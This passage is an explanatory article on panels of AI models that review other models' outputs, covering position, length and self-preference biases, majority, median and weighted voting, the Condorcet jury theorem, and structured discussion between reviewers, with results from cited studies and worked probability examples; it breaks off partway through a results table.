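# Deliberation and voting among AI models that review other models' outputs

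## What a panel of AI reviewers is and how it reaches a verdict

A panel of AI reviewers consists of two or more AI models that judge the same output of another model, together with a procedure for combining their judgments into one verdict. The output can be an answer to a medical question, a piece of code, a research paper or a message that might do harm. Each judging model is called a reviewer (also a judge, juror or evaluator), and the model whose work it judges is called the author model. Some developers want the reviewers to vote without seeing one another's opinions, while others want them to argue first. Developers also disagree about how many reviewers it should take to block an approval.

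### Why models review other models

People use models to review other models' outputs mostly because there is too much for people to read. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 model judgments of medical answers and consultations, each ranking eight candidates. They describe human review at that scale as untenable in cost and time. Models are also cheap and quick. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five current language models compare pairs of answers. A thousand comparisons cost between US$0.31 and US$7.28, depending on the model, and each took roughly three to six seconds.

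Five reviewers cost more to run than one, so the case for a panel has to start with the flaws of a single reviewer. Researchers usually name three biases.

- Position bias: the verdict between two answers depends on which comes first. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for two models from 2024 in the test by Lukassen and colleagues, beyond the changes that a plain repeat produces, but at most 6 for the five models from 2026.
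- Length bias: the reviewer rewards or punishes length whatever the content. Most models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, while all five 2026 models of Lukassen and colleagues marked padded answers down.
- Self-preference: the reviewer favours its own model's work. All eight models that Ansari and colleagues tested did so with authorship hidden, placing their own answers 1.22 ranks higher on average than the other models placed the same answers.

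Position bias is the best known of these, but it is now probably the weakest reason to use a panel. Self-preference seems to be a better reason, though this may depend on the task. *CAREBench* (2026), which grades how models respond to child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of reviewers grading their own model family more leniently.

### The steps of a panel decision

Each reviewer first receives the output, usually along with the task that the author model faced and a list of criteria. The designer also decides what information to hide from reviewers. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where twelve models judge one another, the final ranking uses only judgments made with names removed and answers shuffled, and it excludes every model's rating of itself. Removing names does not eliminate reviewers' preference for their own outputs. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written what,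 this bias shrank slightly, so the reviewers were presumably responding to something in the text itself. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated legal consultations, addresses the bias by excluding any reviewer whose developer also made the author model.

The reviewer then returns a judgment, which may be a plain approve or reject, a score, or a preference between two or more outputs. The software behind CVS Health's *Panel of LLM Judges* accepts scores as true, false or uncertain, on a continuous scale, or as steps on a rating scale, and can also prompt for an explanation. The format limits what the panel can find out. A preference between two answers doesn't show whether both are bad, and a score can't be used to approve or reject an output until someone sets a pass mark.

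In the simplest design, no reviewer sees another's opinion before the verdict. Deliberation is any exchange in which reviewers see each other's verdicts or reasons and may revise their own before the final vote. It can range from one look at the other votes to several rounds of argument.

A voting rule then turns the judgments into the panel's verdict. Under majority rule, the panel approves an output when more than half of the reviewers approve it, so one poor reviewer does little damage as long as the others are sound. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws in research proposals and had three small models decide whether an AI-written review had caught each flaw. On 50 cases that a person had also graded, two of the models agreed with the person every time and the third much less often, so the majority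 matched the person every time. In a panel of three, the third reviewer's vote affects the verdict only when the other two disagree. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) grades answers by majority among GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT and Claude, the pair that agreed most often, disagreed on 11.1% of items, and Gemini's vote decided those.

When reviewers give scores instead of votes, a panel can combine them by taking the average or the median. A single extreme score can shift the average a lot, while the median is the middle score and so works much like a majority vote. *DLawBench* uses the median for this reason. If three reviewers give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, the score most of them chose, while the average is 0.67. Across 168,383 sets of three scores, averaging would have moved more than half of the results by over 0.05 on the two criteria that call for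 the most case-specific judgment. A designer can also weight the average towards better reviewers. In *CAREBench* that brought a modest gain for the work of calibrating the weights, raising agreement with human graders from 0.50 to 0.55 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A stricter rule is unanimity, under which the panel approves an output only if every reviewer does. When reviewers give scores, taking the lowest one has the same effect. The opposite rule accepts an output if any one reviewer approves it. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the trade-off between the two rules in classifying speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the most trustworthy labels, with 93.0% of the speakers they marked as members of the public correctly identified. Accepting a label from either classifier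 found the largest share of the public speakers, 85.4%. A majority vote of three gave the best balance of the two measures.

The last arrangement does without counting. A chair is a model that reads the reviewers' opinions and issues the final verdict alone, and it may side with a minority of one if that reviewer's reasons look better. (A veto, by contrast, lets one named reviewer reject an output but not approve it.)

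Once the panel reaches a verdict, a program may act on it automatically by merging the code or withholding the message, or a person may receive it as advice. In a benchmark, the verdict counts toward a score.

### LLM Council and Model Council

Andrej Karpathy's LLM (large language model) Council combines most of these steps in one small program. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, wrote it over a weekend in November 2025 because he wanted to read a book with several models. According to VentureBeat, he released it with a warning that he would not support it. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) includes his description of the program's three stages. First, the program sends the user's question to several models, such as GPT 5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which answer separately. It then shows the models one another's answers, with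 the names removed, and asks them to rank the answers. Last, a "Chairman" model uses the answers and rankings to write the final response.

In this procedure, every member writes an answer and reviews answers by ranking them. The members see each other's answers but do not revise their own, so there is no deliberation in the sense above. The rankings are not binding, because the chair writes the result.

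Thorne and colleagues adapted the procedure to review outside work, in this case grant proposals. Five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, each wrote a review and ranked the others' reviews blind, and a chair then wrote the synthesis. This council caught planted flaws no better than one model reading the proposal once (both had a detection score of 0.17 out of 1) and used far more computation. A model that read the proposal section by section scored higher, at 0.29. However, all five personas ran on one family of models, so the result is weak evidence about councils made up of more varied models.

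Companies have since sold the idea as a product. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. It runs one question through three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0, according to the technology news site CIOL. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a feature of the same name, which keeps the full reports from a GPT model and a Claude model, adds a summary of where they agree and differ, and leaves the verdict to the user.

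### Two kinds of error and a panel of five

A panel can accept an output that is wrong or harmful (a false approval) or reject one that is sound (a false rejection). Counting either error requires a ground truth to score the verdict against, such as a test result, an error that the experimenter planted, or a human label. The two errors are rarely equally serious. Rejecting good code might waste an afternoon, while approving bad code may open a security hole.

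Take five reviewers, each of whom approves a sound output with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Each reviewer alone therefore has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false approval rate of 30%. Suppose also that the reviewers err independently: once it is settled whether an output is sound or bad, one reviewer's vote gives no clue to the next one's. If each approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least three of the five approve is

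$$P(\text{majority approves}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{5-k}$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which *k* reviewers approve. There are ten ways to pick three, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five. For a sound output, with *p* = 0.9, the three terms are

$$0.07290 + 0.32805 + 0.59049 = 0.99144$$

and for a bad output, with *p* = 0.3, they are

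$$0.13230 + 0.02835 + 0.00243 = 0.16308$$

So the majority approves 99.1% of sound outputs and 16.3% of bad ones. Voting cuts the false rejection rate from 10% to 0.9%, but it cuts the false approval rate by slightly less than half. Majority voting helps most where the individual reviewers are already accurate, and these reviewers are better at recognising sound work than at catching bad work.

The full spread of votes is worth having, because every rule that counts approvals can be read off it:

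| Reviewers approving | Chance if the output is sound | Chance if the output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 30.9% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 36.0% |
| 0 | under 0.1% | 16.8% |

The row for three approvals shows that a bad output is almost twice as likely as a sound one to receive a 3–2 vote in favour. If sound and bad outputs are equally common, about 64% of the outputs that pass by 3–2 are bad, even though the panel as a whole performs well. Someone who sees only the verdict "approved" can't tell these outputs from those that passed by a wider margin.

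Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make a similar point about margins in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall but in only 84.5% of those where the vote is 8–6. They also warn against reading too much into the mere presence of a split. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers vote for each side in about 61% of cases.

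### The Condorcet jury theorem

The arithmetic above is an instance of a result that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785 with human juries and assemblies in mind. The modern version, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a group that chooses by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

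If each vote is independent and has a 0.7 probability of being right, the share of right votes settles near 70% as reviewers are added, so the majority is increasingly likely to be right. In the five-reviewer example, expanding the panel to nine lowers the false approval rate from 16.3% to 9.9%, and expanding it to fifteen lowers the rate to 5.0%.

The first condition requires reviewers to be right more than half the time on sound outputs and also on bad ones, not just on average across the two. The five in the example meet it (0.9 and 0.7). If reviewers do worse than chance on one kind of output, each added pair makes the majority's verdicts on that kind less accurate. For example, if each reviewer approves a class of subtly flawed code with probability 0.6, a majority of five would approve 68.3% of it and a majority of nine 73.3%. A developer can check the condition one model at a time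 by giving the reviewer outputs with a known ground truth, counting its errors on each kind, and replacing it if it fails.

Independence is harder to establish, because it is a property of the group and can't be shown by testing a single reviewer. Secret voting doesn't guarantee it either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence each other can still err together when something has influenced them all, such as the same misleading witness or the same training in how to weigh evidence. AI reviewers share many such influences, including the output they read, their instructions, and some of their training text. A panel of the five 2026 models that marked down padded answers would keep that bias, because every member would share it.

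If the five reviewers in the example always approved the same bad outputs, the panel would approve 30% of them, the same as a single reviewer, at five times the cost. Real panels fall between this and the 16.3% of the calculation, possibly much closer to 30%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) therefore treats independence as a central concern for any safety claim based on such a vote.

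Most disagreements about panel design concern the reviewers' independence. Those who favour separate votes from different models want to preserve whatever independence the reviewers have. Discussion reduces that independence, because a reviewer that reads another's argument may adopt its mistakes. Its defenders think this loss is acceptable if discussion makes the reviewers right more often.

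## The case for separate votes from different models

Supporters of separate votes point out that each model has its own biases as a reviewer. One is lenient, another is strict, and a third scores long answers too highly. Averaging can reduce these errors even if nobody knows each reviewer's bias in advance. If three reviewers score an output 0.4 points too high, 0.3 too low and 0.1 too high, their average is off by less than 0.1. The errors only cancel if the biases differ, so supporters recommend using models from different developers. They also recommend that the reviewers not confer, because one reviewer's bias may spread to the rest.

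The other arguments are practical. Three small models can cost less than one large one, and reviewers that don't exchange messages can all run at the same time. A mixed panel also ensures that no model is the only judge of outputs from its own developer's models. Self-preference persists even when names are removed, so outvoting it is one of the few remedies available.

### Three small models against GPT-4

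*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made this case when GPT-4 was usually the single reviewer. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, formed a panel from three models smaller than GPT-4, which were Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Most of their tests used factual questions, some of which took several searches to answer. Each reviewer saw the question and a reference answer and marked the author model's answer correct or incorrect, and the majority decided the panel's verdict. For 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, the reviewers gave scores from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these scores because three reviewers often produced no clear majority.

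Agreement with human graders on three sets of questions, measured by kappa, was as follows:

| Reviewer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. On the Chatbot Arena prompts, its ranking of models correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from users' votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for the best panel members.

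However, GPT-4 was a weak baseline here. Each panel member alone beat it on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The panel's kappa was 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member's on those two sets, and 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. Kohli later found that the best single reviewer beat every voting method on three of four datasets. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was overthinking a matching task. When they told it not to, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. So most of the headline gain there probably came from replacing a badly prompted reviewer, with little from voting.

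The remaining argument for a panel is that it protects developers from choosing the wrong single reviewer. Haiku was the best member on two datasets and Command R on the third, and a developer without human labels can't tell which to pick. The panel came first or second on all three. Its errors also varied the least from model to model. When the researchers compared the accuracy that each reviewer assigned to various models with the accuracy that people assigned, the panel's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one dataset, each model graded itself more generously than any other reviewer did, but in a panel of three its own grade is only one vote. The researchers did not test the panel on mathematics or reasoning.

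### A council of twenty models

Someone still has to choose the three reviewers and write the test. In *Language Model Council* (2024, presented at NAACL 2025), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave both jobs to the whole group of models. They had 20 models from eight organisations rank one another on emotional intelligence, a subject on which people often disagree. Each model expanded five short scenarios into first-person dilemmas, and every model then answered all 100. Each model also judged all the answers by comparing them with those of one reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, making each comparison twice with the order swapped to offset position bias.

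The researchers measured how many pairs of models the final ranking could distinguish, meaning that the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap. The average single reviewer distinguished 53.3% of pairs. A majority vote on each comparison raised this to 73.7%, the same as Mistral Large achieved alone, and counting all 20 votes as separate results raised it to 90.5%. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because twenty times as many votes will narrow almost any confidence interval, and the calculation treats the votes as separate evidence even where reviewers share a mistake.

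A decisive ranking can still be wrong, so agreement with people matters more. Zhao and colleagues had 102 people judge answers from nine of the models. The full council's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.92, while a council of the smallest models and another of four top models each reached 0.88. With nine models, that gap is equivalent to a couple of adjacent models swapping places. A few single reviewers did about as well as the full council.

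The council seems to have diluted self-preference. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did, yet the ranking hardly changed when the researchers excluded models' judgments of themselves. But voting could not correct a flaw in the set-up, because all 20 reviewers compared responses with those of the same reference model. Qwen-1.5-110B ranked first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it ranked only 20th on Chatbot Arena. The researchers suspect that it benefited because the reference model was a smaller model from the same family.

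### Giving better reviewers more weight

Equal votes waste information when some reviewers are better than others. A developer with enough labelled examples can simply measure each reviewer's accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates it without any labels, from the pattern of agreement between reviewers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as an alternation between two estimates, which for approve-or-reject votes works like this:

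1. Start with a provisional verdict on every output, such as the majority's.
2. Treat those verdicts as true, and count how often each reviewer approved the sound outputs and how often it approved the bad ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. If π is the share of outputs that are sound and *v*ⱼ is the vote of reviewer *j*, then

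$$P(\text{sound} \mid v) = \frac{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{sound})}{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{sound}) + (1-\pi) \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose reviewer A approves 95% of sound outputs and 10% of bad ones, while B and C each approve 70% of sound outputs and 50% of bad ones. A rejects an output that B and C approve. The chance of these votes is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if the output is sound, and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 if it is bad. If half of all outputs are sound, this one has about a 10% chance of being sound, but a majority vote would have approved it.

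Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the reviewers err independently, an assumption that *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states explicitly. If B and C tend to make the same mistakes, the method can treat their agreement as evidence of reliability and give them more weight. On one dataset, Dawid-Skene did worse than a simple majority vote, which Kohli attributes to correlated errors of this kind.

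Dawid-Skene also needs a lot of data. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested it on scores from five reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. On 1,600 news summaries, its results had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for the plain average. With only 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared, at 0.529 against 0.526. On a five-point scale, the method has to estimate a table of 25 cells for each reviewer, or 125 for the panel, and 50 summaries supply only 250 scores. Approve-or-reject votes should need less data, since the method estimates only two rates per reviewer.

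Ahn's own method describes each reviewer with five numbers instead of 25: one for how closely its scores follow quality, and four for where it draws the lines between grades. It reached 0.550 with 50 summaries, but that panel was deliberately uneven. Across 30 randomly drawn panels, the gain over the plain average was much smaller (0.518 against 0.510). Weighting helped most where some reviewers agreed with the rest far more than others did, and a developer can check for that before paying for human labels.

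When reviewers are good at some things and bad at others, their weights can also change from one output to the next. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used such weights and beat the strongest single reviewer in 12 of 16 test settings, with an average gain of 0.039 in rank correlation across all 16. It also found that the best way to combine scores depended on the task and the panel, so a developer can't safely copy a method from someone else's results.

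### Calling a third reviewer only to break a tie

A panel can also save money by collecting fewer votes. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) propose a method, which they later renamed CLEV, that asks two reviewers first and calls a third only if they disagree. With approve-or-reject votes, this gives the same verdicts as a majority of three.

The number of votes saved depends on how often the first two reviewers disagree. Badshah and Sajjad used Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-3.5 as the tie-breaker, to check factual answers against a reference. The disagreement rate reached 20.3% on TriviaQA and 44.3% on FreshQA, which asks about recent events. At those rates, the panel needs an average of 2.2 votes per answer on TriviaQA and 2.4 on FreshQA, instead of three. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, where GPT and Claude disagreed on 11.1% of items, the same routine would have saved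 about 30% of the votes without changing any result.

These experiments also give better evidence for voting itself than the comparison with GPT-4 does. In all 16 combinations of author model and dataset for which Badshah and Sajjad report kappa, the panel agreed with the human majority more closely than any single reviewer did, including DeepSeek-V3, which was not on the panel. For Llama's answers to Natural Questions, the panel's kappa was 0.927, compared with 0.833 for the best single reviewer. A gain that large is possible only if the reviewers mostly make mistakes on different answers.

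The models are old by now. The reviewers shared some mistakes even though they had a reference answer to compare against. On FreshQA, individual reviewers tended to accept outdated answers as correct. When the first two reviewers both do this, the panel accepts the answer.

### Limiting the damage from one broken reviewer

Some reviewers don't merely judge badly but fail outright. A model may refuse to answer or return text that the scoring program can't read, and the program may then record a zero. The effect on a panel of five, scoring out of 10, depends on the voting rule:

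| What happened | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five work | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| The program records one 8 as 0 | 7, 8, 0, 8, 9 | 6.4 | 8 |
| The program misreads one 8 as 80 | 7, 8, 80, 8, 9 | 22.4 | 8 |

The recorded zero would pull the mean below a pass mark of 7, so the panel would reject an output that all five reviewers liked. A bigger panel doesn't help if the same share of its members fail. When one reviewer in five is off by 8 points in the same direction, the mean is off by 1.6 points whether the panel has five members or fifty. The median stays within the range of the working reviewers' scores as long as fewer than half of the panel has failed.

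Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, counted such failures among 13 open-weight models. On average the program could not read 0.6% of the scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed a third of the time. Their remedy extends the median to reviewers who score several criteria at once. If *y*ᵢ is the list of scores from reviewer *i*, the panel's verdict is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all the lists:

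$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the reviewers' scores. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a reviewer has more influence on it the further away its scores are. With the geometric median, every reviewer has the same influence at any distance. Taking the median of each criterion separately would miss some failures. Suppose the right scores are 2.5 out of 5 on both criteria and a broken reviewer gives 0 and 5. Each score is plausible alone, but the pair is far from the other reviewers' pairs.

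To test this, the researchers replaced 30% of the scores with random combinations of the lowest and highest marks. Three small models with a total of 38 billion parameters had a typical error of 1.18 when their scores were combined with the geometric median and 1.45 with the mean. Mistral Large 3, a single reviewer with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 with the same corruption. A single reviewer has no other scores to offset a corrupted one, and 30% is far above most natural failure rates, so this result is weak evidence about whether small panels judge better in ordinary use.

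The most dramatic result, an error of about 9 instead of nearly 5,000, came from injecting scores far off the scale. Under any voting rule, a program could stop such scores by checking that each one is in range and requesting a new one if it isn't. That check would not catch a reviewer that gives everything top marks, but the geometric median helps protect against one. With no corruption, it usually added about 1% to the error, and at most 6.4%. Acharya and colleagues also found that the mean does slightly better when reviewers are imprecise but not biased.

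### How many reviewers are enough

Most of these panels used models that developers have since replaced. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and 500 for toxicity, using three prompts of different lengths and four rating scales. People had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7. Bias here means how far, on average, a reviewer's ratings are above or below the human ones.

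Averaging three different models cut the bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. Part of this reduction came from also mixing prompts and scales, since the cuts were 27.9% and 18.6% when the three models shared the same prompt and scale. Keeping one model and varying only its prompt or scale generally helped less, which supports the claim that most of the reduction comes from using different models. Going from one reviewer to two brought the largest gain, and reviewers beyond the third added little.

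Some reduction in bias is guaranteed, because averaging a reviewer that rates too high with one that rates too low must bring the result closer to the middle. The main finding is that current models lean in different directions, and that each leans the same way on both tasks. The amounts are small, however. On a seven-point scale, a single reviewer was off by an average of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, and a panel of three removes roughly 0.03 and 0.06 points of that error, respectively.

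The leanings were much stronger when the same ten models marked answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong. The models were 96.5% accurate on average, but 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false approvals, compared with 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Another Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written the answers, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect something close to self-preference. A developer that relied on Gemini 3.7 Flash alone would also have had the least accurate of the ten reviewers, at 94.1%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models. They based the ground truth for this task largely on the reviewers' near-unanimous verdicts, so they could not detect errors that almost all the reviewers shared.

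Microsoft's reasons for keeping three reviewers in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* are similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied stricter standards than GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, and pairs of reviewers matched the full panel's verdicts on only 78% to 89% of items, depending on the pair. The benchmark also grades newer or identical models from the same three developers, so each developer's model casts one of the three votes on that developer's own products. Regrading the same answers with the same panel changed the scores very little, and less than collecting new answers from the models that wrote them. Microsoft concludes that extra money should go to collecting more answers rather than to repeated grading.

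The 78% to 89% range is weaker support for a third reviewer than it seems, because it mostly measures how often each pair agrees. It shows that the third vote often decides the outcome, but checking whether that vote is usually correct would require human labels on the disputed items.

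## The case for discussion before the vote

A vote count leaves out the reasons behind the votes. If one reviewer finds a flaw that the others missed, the majority outvotes it. Supporters of discussion want the other reviewers to read that reviewer's reason and then vote again. Checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it, so a reviewer that overlooked a bug can often confirm it once another reviewer points to the line.

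Averaging or weighting the reviewers' scores doesn't correct for a flaw that most reviewers miss. Averaging cancels biases in different directions, but missing the flaw pushes most of the scores the same way. Weights reflect how good a reviewer is in general, and the one that found the flaw may be no better than the rest on other outputs.

### An example with one informed reviewer

Suppose reviewers A, B and C judge a code change, and sound and bad changes are equally common. All three see that the change passes its tests, which sound changes do four times as often as bad ones. Only C reads the error log, which contains an entry that is 50 times as likely to appear if the change is bad as if it is sound.

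By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the change is sound. A and B have odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, so they approve. C has odds of 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08, or a 7% chance, so it rejects. The panel therefore approves a change that has a 93% chance of being bad. If C posts the log entry before the vote and the others confirm it, all three put the chance that the change is sound at 7% and reject it.

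Sharing the votes without the reasons would not be enough. If each reviewer estimates that the others approve 90% of sound changes and 30% of bad ones, B's approval triples A's odds that the change is sound, and C's rejection divides them by 7. A's odds fall from 4 to 4 × 3 ÷ 7, or about 1.7, so A still approves, and so does B.

| What the reviewers share | A and B: chance that it is sound | C: chance that it is sound | Verdict |
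|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 7% | Approved 2–1 |
| Votes only | 63% | 42% | Approved 2–1 |
| Votes and reasons | 7% | 7% | Rejected 3–0 |

In the second row, A has counted the test results twice, because B's approval is based on the same tests. If A ignored B's vote, it would put the chance at 36% and reject. But A has no basis for ignoring the vote unless B explains it.

The example assumes that C read the log correctly. If C had misread it and the others had accepted its reading, discussion would have turned a correct approval into a unanimous but incorrect rejection.

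### The first experiments, in 2023

Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, had two reviewers separately choose the better of two answers, then read each other's reviews and reply in turn. On 140 questions that called for long answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with human experts 72.9% of the time and Claude alone 67.1%. After discussion, the pair agreed with the experts 74.3% of the time if GPT-4 spoke first and 72.9% if Claude did. The pair therefore matched the experts on eight to ten more questions than Claude alone, but on at most two more than GPT-4 alone.

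Discussion also reduced a bias towards related models. Before discussion, GPT-3.5 preferred answers by its predecessor GPT-3 to human-written ones about 14 percentage points more often than human judges did, and discussion cut the gap to less than 4 points. However, voting did better on a second set of questions, where discussion between GPT-4 and Claude raised accuracy from 35.0% to 36.8%, while a weighted vote among a larger group of models reached 46.3%.

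A month later, *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had copies of one model discuss two answers while playing different roles, such as critic, psychologist and scientist. On 80 open-ended questions, two ChatGPT reviewers matched the human majority 60.0% of the time, compared with 53.8% for one reviewer, a difference of five questions. With GPT-4 the figures were 63.8% and 61.3%, a difference of two questions. The gain disappeared when both ChatGPT reviewers had the same role, and longer discussions brought no clear improvement. Because the comparison was with a single reviewer, some of the gain may have come from adding a second opinion rather than from discussion.

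### How a panel discusses an output

Later protocols differ in detail, but most resemble the one that Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, set out:

1. Each reviewer judges the output alone and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. The program shows every reviewer the verdicts and reasons of the others.
3. Each reviewer writes a new verdict, which may be the same as before.
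4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until all the reviewers agree or the panel reaches a limit, which was ten rounds in these experiments.
5. If the reviewers still disagree, the majority of the latest verdicts decides.

The first step matters even though later verdicts replace the initial ones. It lets each reviewer notice things before the others influence it, and it records how a vote without discussion would have gone.

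Reviewers can exchange reasons simultaneously or one at a time. If they all write at once, they see only messages from earlier rounds. If they take turns, each reviewer also reads what the others have already written in the current round. In the example above, A and B would read about the log entry before replying if C wrote first, but not until the next round if C wrote last.

Simultaneous exchange is faster than one-at-a-time exchange and removes the effect of speaking order, which can be large. Li, Patel and Du found that reviewers rarely changed their judgments when they spoke first. GPT-4 never did, and Claude did so only twice. But Chan and colleagues got better results with one-at-a-time exchange, at 60.0% against 55.0%. That gap is only four questions, which is too small to settle which method is better.

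Reviewers should probably argue for the verdict they reached. Hu and colleagues also tried an older method that assigns debaters to opposite sides and lets a judge decide. It did worse than a plain majority vote on all five benchmarks where they compared the two. They suspect giving the wrong side equal time helps it persuade the judge.

### A theorem in favour of discussion

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that discussion beats majority voting. In their model, each reviewer judges a task through a latent concept, meaning an unstated interpretation of what the task is about. One reviewer might ask which answer follows the instructions, for example, and another which is better written. One concept, θ*, is the true one. If reviewer *i* has parameters φᵢ and sees the task *x* and the previous round's responses *Z*ᵗ, then the probability of its next response *z* is

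$$P(z_i^{t+1} \mid x, Z^t, \phi_i) \propto \sum_{\theta} P(z_i^{t+1} \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(x \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(\theta \mid \phi_i) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j^{t} \mid \theta, \phi_i)$$

The product on the right measures how well a concept explains what all *n* reviewers wrote. The two terms before it measure how well the concept fits the task and how plausible the reviewer found it beforehand. A response that makes more sense under the true concept therefore shifts every reader towards that concept and the answers that go with it.

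The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Once the concept is fixed, a response depends only on that concept and the model that wrote it, and the reviewers respond independently.
- Each reviewer is more likely to be right under the true concept than under any other.
- The task is more likely to arise under the true concept than under any other.
- No reviewer rules out any concept in advance.
- At least one response in the first round is more likely under the true concept than under any other.

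If *y* is the right answer, *MV*(*Z*⁰) the majority verdict before discussion and *D*(*Z*ᵀ) the verdict after *T* rounds, the theorem states that

$$P\big(D(Z^T) = y\big) > P\big(MV(Z^0) = y\big)$$

The argument is that one well-founded response raises the reviewers' expected accuracy in the next round, and that this repeats, so average accuracy rises in every round. After enough rounds, the panel would be more accurate than the first majority vote.

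The first and last steps are weaker than they look. One good response can raise accuracy only if the others don't outweigh it. Suppose the good response favours the true concept by 10 to 1, while six others each favour the same wrong concept by 2 to 1. The combined odds of the true concept against the wrong one are 10 to 64, so the reviewers move towards the wrong concept.

The last step assumes that the first majority vote is barely more accurate than the average reviewer, but under the Condorcet jury theorem it can be much more accurate. In the earlier example, voting among five independent reviewers raised accuracy on bad outputs by almost 14 points, and discussion would have to add as much just to match it. The theorem about discussion therefore describes how discussion could beat voting, but doesn't show that it will. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*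 (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside an opposing theorem, in which discussion among interchangeable reviewers leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

### Gains in practice and when to stop

Hu and colleagues tested discussion with panels of seven copies of the same model. The best results came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the models they used:

| Benchmark | What the reviewers judge | One reviewer | Majority of seven | After discussion |
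|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Which answer follows the instructions | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Which of three answers is true | 69.5% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| JudgeAnything | Which answer about an image is better | 81.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| JudgeBench | Which of two answers is better | 63.7% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| MLLM-Judge | Which answer to a visual task is better | 67.5% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
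| BIG-Bench | Whether a statement about sport is plausible | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

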